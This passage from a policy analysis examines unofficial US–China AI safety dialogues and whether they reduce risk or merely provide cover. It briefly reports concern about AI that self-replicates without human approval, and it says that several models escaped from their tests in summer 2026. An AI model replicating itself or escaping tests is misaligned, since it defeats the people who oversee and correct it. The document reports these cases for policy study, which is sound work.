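The military understanding has a similar history to the nuclear one. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed in 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. But since 2012, Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An American official who proposed the idea in Shenzhen could have taken it from either source.

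The evidence that unofficial participants have access to officials is better. In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton, a co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees and the namesake of Brookings's China centre. Wang told them that the two countries should discuss common rules for AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent gave his speech of 10 November to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogues. But the published accounts of both events mostly show an official explaining policy to private citizens. The officials may also have taken ideas from the citizens, but neither account shows this.

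### Similar words in China, Britain and the United Nations

Scientists sometimes point to official texts that resemble their own as evidence of influence. An unusual phrase is much better evidence than a common one, because officials were less likely to use it anyway. Suppose a phrase had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a government text if the scientists had influenced it, and an 80 per cent chance if they had not. Finding the phrase would multiply the odds of influence by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If the chances were 50 and 10 per cent, the odds would rise fivefold.

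"Human control" is a common phrase in China. Xi and Wang both used it in autumn 2026, and the scientists' 2024 statements were largely about the danger of losing that control. But Xue Lan's advisory body had already used similar language in 2021, before the scientists first met.

Early-warning thresholds are a more distinctive idea. The scientists proposed them in Venice in September 2024, and five months later the new China AI Safety and Development Association circulated a similar proposal. Andrew Yao signed the Venice statement and gave the main speech at the association's launch, so the first proposal could plausibly have influenced the second. The evidence of influence after that is much weaker. The Politburo referred to warnings and emergencies in April 2025, but Chinese officials also use this kind of language for floods and epidemics.

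Governments published the Bletchley Declaration in Britain a day after the scientists' first statement. Officials had negotiated the text in advance, so the scientists' statement could hardly have shaped it. In the declaration, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, as the scientists had, but did not adopt the scientists' target for spending on safety research.

A closer match appeared in Seoul in May 2024, when Britain, the United States and other governments, though not China, issued a ministerial statement on severe risks from AI. One of the risks was AI that replicates itself "without explicit human approval or permission". Two months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had used "without explicit human approval" about the same behaviour. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that someone who drafted the Seoul text had read the Beijing one. Yoshua Bengio,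 who signed the Beijing statement, was also leading the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. But companies and testing organisations were already studying self-replication in 2023, so the scientists may have supplied only the wording for a concern that officials already had.

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed an international scientific panel on AI in September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting. The advisory body's members included Zeng Yi, who had signed the first of the scientists' statements, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the dialogues. Both could put ideas to the UN directly. If the body's proposals resemble the scientists' texts, the members may have brought ideas from the dialogues, or they may have held the same views all along.

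### Non-state actors on the official agenda

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 concentrated on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent named non-state actors as the concern of the planned official talks about four weeks later. Since then the two governments have taken up some of the London proposals in part and left others alone:

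| London proposal | Position of the two governments by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prevent misuse by non-state actors | Bessent named this as an aim of the talks |
| Test powerful models before release | Bessent expected to exchange testing methods; no joint rule |
| Share signs of AI-enabled attacks | A channel for "incidents", which neither government has publicly defined |
| A legal compact with thresholds that can delay a release | Nothing agreed; Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails |
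| Special precautions for open-weight models | No joint measure |

The scientists may have influenced Bessent, but both may instead have been responding to the newest models, which would explain the timing at least as well. The scientists based their warning on what those models could do, and Bessent mentioned one of them, Mythos, by name. Anyone who followed the news that spring could have reached the same conclusion. Private talks had also already covered the subject. American and Chinese biosecurity experts had published a joint statement about non-state actors in February, and Edelman said in July that both countries were clearly worried about such actors obtaining AI for hacking or biological weapons. An official could have heard this from several groups, or from the intelligence agencies, without having read the London statement.

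Non-state actors are also an obvious subject for diplomats, since neither government has to discuss its own hackers. Adoption of a less obvious idea, such as the London advice on open-weight models, would be a sign of influence. The scientists had asked for filtered training data and delayed releases, but both governments have considered different restrictions. In July 2026 Quartz reported that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. These restrictions would change who could use a Chinese model, but would not make it less useful to a criminal who obtained a copy.

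## Whether unofficial dialogues reduce risk or provide cover

Unofficial talks could make AI less dangerous without changing any official text, for example by correcting a false belief about what a rival is building. They could also do harm by making governments and companies look responsible while they carry on as before. This dispute became more public around the Beijing summit of May 2026, when American senators, former officials and Chinese commentators argued over whether the United States and China should discuss AI safety at all. Most of them were discussing the planned official dialogue. Many of their arguments also apply to unofficial talks, although private participants have no concessions to make.

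### Talking while racing

Thorbecke (2026) complains in a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that Silicon Valley's leaders predict disaster from AI but keep racing to build it, often saying that China leaves them no choice. Thorbecke adds that the fiercest pressure on these companies seems to come from one another. Thorbecke favours narrow talks, but a harsher critic could say that dialogues suit such companies, because signing a statement requires almost nothing of them and gives them something to mention when legislators ask what they are doing about the danger.

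A government can use an official dialogue in the same way. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, a podcast episode on the May summit, argues that strategic competition makes genuine cooperation impossible, however well the two presidents get on. It treats the American proposal for AI talks as leverage in an "otherwise empty summit".

Defenders reply that a country can compete and still want to avoid a catastrophe. Jake Sullivan worked to keep the American lead in AI as President Biden's national security adviser. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Edelman says his dialogue depends on mutual interest, not trust, which leads to the same conclusion because the talks can be useful without either country slowing down first.

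Some evidence fits poorly with the idea that the dialogues provide cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere kept their 2023 meetings with Chinese experts secret, which makes it less likely that they were seeking public credit. President Trump also does not seem to need an excuse to race. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) quotes his post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in which he presented his own leadership and regulatory authority as sufficient protection against the risks.

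The accusation that dialogues provide cover is more plausible when a company gains credit for a promise it does not keep. Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, had not published its promised safety framework by June 2026. But nobody has shown that the signature led regulators to treat the company more leniently.

### What a rival can learn

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senators did not divide strictly by party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported a dialogue, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to one but wanted to know the details.

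Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, sees the exchange of information as a benefit. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Chu called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going". According to Chow, Chu added that without it Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

This argument may persuade American hawks, but it could damage the talks. If Americans value a dialogue because it reveals weaknesses they can exploit, Chinese participants have good reason to say less. Thorbecke proposes an aim that both countries could accept more easily. Each would learn what the other fears from AI and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness.

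To protect secrets, Singer would let experts discuss how to organise a red team, but not the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. Chinese laboratories may also need less help than critics assume. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's.

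No AI dialogue is publicly known to have given away an important secret, but a successful leak would probably stay hidden. Companies can at least refuse requests. Semafor, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic denied a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

### "Chips for safety"

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. Critics fear that Beijing enters safety talks hoping for such a deal. Singer, who convenes unofficial dialogues himself, wants Washington to reject it, as it did in 2024. By his account, the Chinese experts at that year's official talks in Geneva wanted to get the controls lifted. The deal would also favor China, which could keep using the chips after quietly dropping its safety measures, and outsiders might not notice.

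Some people in Beijing have the opposite suspicion. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first saw the Mythos model as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication, whether or not it gets chips.

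Events in 2026 do not fit a simple trade of AI dialogue for access to chips. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, but the Chinese government held up the purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology. In November, two months after the governments began their AI dialogue, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing.

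The governments could still make a trade, since they held that first dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, and Global Times lists tariff cuts among the subjects of the same round. Thorbecke wants the governments to keep AI safety separate from the economic contest. This is easier in an unofficial dialogue, because its members cannot offer anyone chips. They can still encourage a trade indirectly by telling officials at home that cooperation on safety is impossible until the controls are lifted.

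### Restraint on one side only

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks on shared concerns and crisis channels because these would not constrain American AI development. But it warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, since rivals could catch up if the United States held back its own companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

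These examples are stronger evidence against promises that nobody can check than against limits in general. Nobody inspects compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but inspectors confirmed that both superpowers destroyed the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

Others want the talks to go further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged officials to discuss the speed of frontier AI development at their September meeting. A slower pace would not be one-sided if both countries accepted it and could verify it, but verification methods still need research.

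Even without a treaty, unofficial talks could also lead to one-sided restraint if they persuaded researchers in only one country to slow down. There is no sign that this has happened, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and CICIR's worry about slow progress suggest that neither government would want its own researchers to do so.

### Who attends, and whom they should press

Another complaint is that dialogues bring together people who already agree and cannot commit anyone else. This applies fairly well to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but broader dialogues include more disagreement. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy held its annual US–China Track II meeting just before the May summit. Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, report that participants disagreed about the causes of tension and how to respond,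 but agreed that competition would continue and that leaving it unmanaged was too dangerous. Yet all of them had been willing to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what hardliners in either capital would accept.

Private participants cannot replace officials because they cannot commit a state. Sullivan acknowledges their efforts but sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Unofficial talks could delay official ones if leaders pointed to them as proof that the two countries were already talking. However, the change of administration in Washington and the dispute over chips better explain the long gap in official talks after May 2024 than do the private experts' meetings, which continued during it. People in the unofficial talks wanted the gap to end, and Xiao, for instance, called its length "remarkable".

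Defenders also say that private experts keep ideas ready until leaders want them. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) appeared more than two years before the governments agreed on a channel. But it was an article, not the product of a dialogue, so ideas can evidently be kept ready without meetings. A dialogue adds something if participants from the other country show that they could accept the idea, or if the group works out details that a single author could not.

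An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise finds that the value of the May summit's AI discussions lies in sustained dialogue rather than immediate breakthroughs. Patience is reasonable when two governments distrust each other. But if continuing the talks is the only measure of success, they will count as successful for as long as people attend, even if they do not reduce risk.

Some critics want scientists to press their own governments first, because a law, unlike a joint statement, can make a company test or delay a model. Thorbecke comes close to this view, arguing that Beijing should start by demanding more of its own industry. The column cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations with any release.

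American scientists have similar work to do at home. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Brookings notes that this is voluntary and that the order disclaims mandatory licensing.

Scientists can take part in dialogues abroad and also push for laws at home, and many have done both. But their time is limited, and a scientist with a good chance of changing a law at home may achieve more by working on that than by attending another meeting abroad. Foreign contacts can also help with domestic work. Legislators often ask why their country should accept rules if its rival will not, and a scientist who has discussed China's rules with the people who draft them can give a better answer.

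Finally, the talks are cheap. The known grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety and their organiser total less than $1 million, far less than companies spend on frontier models. A series could therefore justify its cost even if it had only a small chance of preventing a serious accident. But participants give up little by offering each other assurances, which makes those assurances hard to believe.

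### Cheap and costly promises

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses an extreme case to examine why such assurances are weak. Other governments might fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten their countries' survival, and attack first to prevent it. The United States could promise never to use AI this way, but a government that intended to break the promise would say the same. Scholars call such statements "cheap talk", and Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard example.

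A promise is more believable if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Let *G* be the gain from breaking the promise. In simplified form, different kinds of cost affect the choice as follows:

| What backs the promise | Result if the government keeps it | Result if it breaks it | When it has reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | *G* | Never, if *G* is positive |
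| A sum *S*, spent in advance and never returned | −*S* | *G* − *S* | Never, if *G* is positive |
| A penalty *C* for breaking it, such as a lost reputation | 0 | *G* − *C* | When *C* is larger than *G* |
| A deposit *D*, returned only if it keeps the promise | 0 | *G* − *D* | When *D* is larger than *G* |

Spending money in advance does not change a government's later choice, because the money is gone either way. The spending could still reveal good intentions if only a sincere government would do it. But Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government would gain even more than a sincere one from being trusted, so it would spend the money too.

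A penalty deters leaders from breaking a promise only if it is large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation abroad. Leaders and their aims also change, so a promise that is sincere today may not bind the next president.

As a deposit, for example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this.

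They still see several uses for diplomacy, including Track II. Regular contact provides some evidence of a government's aims, and new evidence when its leaders change. Participants can identify shared gains, such as progress against disease, and find out whether the other side believes their assurances. They also build relationships that governments could use to negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices.

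Most dialogues on AI deal with less extreme problems, where words alone can be enough if the listener can check them. When an American warns a Chinese colleague about a flaw in a widely used program, the colleague can test the program. As the players in the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise discovered, it is harder to believe a government that calls an attack an accident, because the government would say the same about a deliberate one.

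The Soviet Union gave up some secrecy when it admitted American seismologists in 1986. Neither government has publicly made a comparable concession to an unofficial dialogue on AI.

### Testing the two views

People who think the talks reduce risk should expect different results from people who think they are cover. The table compares these expectations with the public record up to early December 2026:

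| What to look at | If talks reduce risk | If talks are cover | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | A company or army changes how it tests or uses AI | New statements, same practices | Testing methods have spread between countries, but with no known link to a dialogue |
| Incidents | The countries exchange reports | They set up a channel and do not use it | The governments agreed on a channel; no exchange is public |
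| Inspection | One side lets the other, or a neutral party, check a claim | Each side asks the other to take its word | None known between the two countries |
| Promises | Signatories keep promises that cost them something | Promises are free, or lapse when they become costly | The 2024 nuclear statement cost little; several American companies weakened their pledges to pause |
| Wording | Texts become more specific | The same phrases return | Mixed |
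| Deadlines | Texts set dates and name who is responsible | No dates | Officials scheduled a November exchange but published no results |
| Spending | Safety's share of research spending rises | No change | Unknown, because companies do not usually publish a separate safety budget |
| Release decisions | Developers delay or restrict a model as a dialogue recommended | No change | Some staged releases, but with no known link to a dialogue |

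The evidence from wording is mixed because the scientists' texts have become more detailed since 2023, while official statements repeatedly focus on human control. The November 2026 understanding on military decisions seems to go beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but neither government has published the new understanding's terms.

The nearest example involved two American companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. An American and a Chinese company would face the same commercial worries, as well as export controls and national security rules.

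The incident channel may provide the clearest test. If AI models escape from their tests again, as several did in the summer of 2026, the government concerned could promptly warn the other government and include details that the latter's experts can check. If the other government's officials learn of the escape from the news instead, the channel will have failed. Outsiders may not find out which happened, because governments could keep a warning secret.

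A poor result on these tests would not prove that the talks provide cover, because a dialogue can be ineffective without shielding anyone. To prove that, critics would need a case in which a company or government used a dialogue to avoid a rule, an inspection or a delay. For example, a lobbyist might tell legislators that a testing law was unnecessary because the company's scientists already met their Chinese counterparts. No clear case of this kind has become public.

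A good result would not prove that the talks worked. Zhipu and ByteDance, whose senior people signed the Beijing red lines, have recently become more careful. The dialogue may have influenced them, but companies that already cared about safety were also more likely to take part. Interviews with the staff who decided on the changes and a comparison with similar companies that stayed away could help separate the two explanations.
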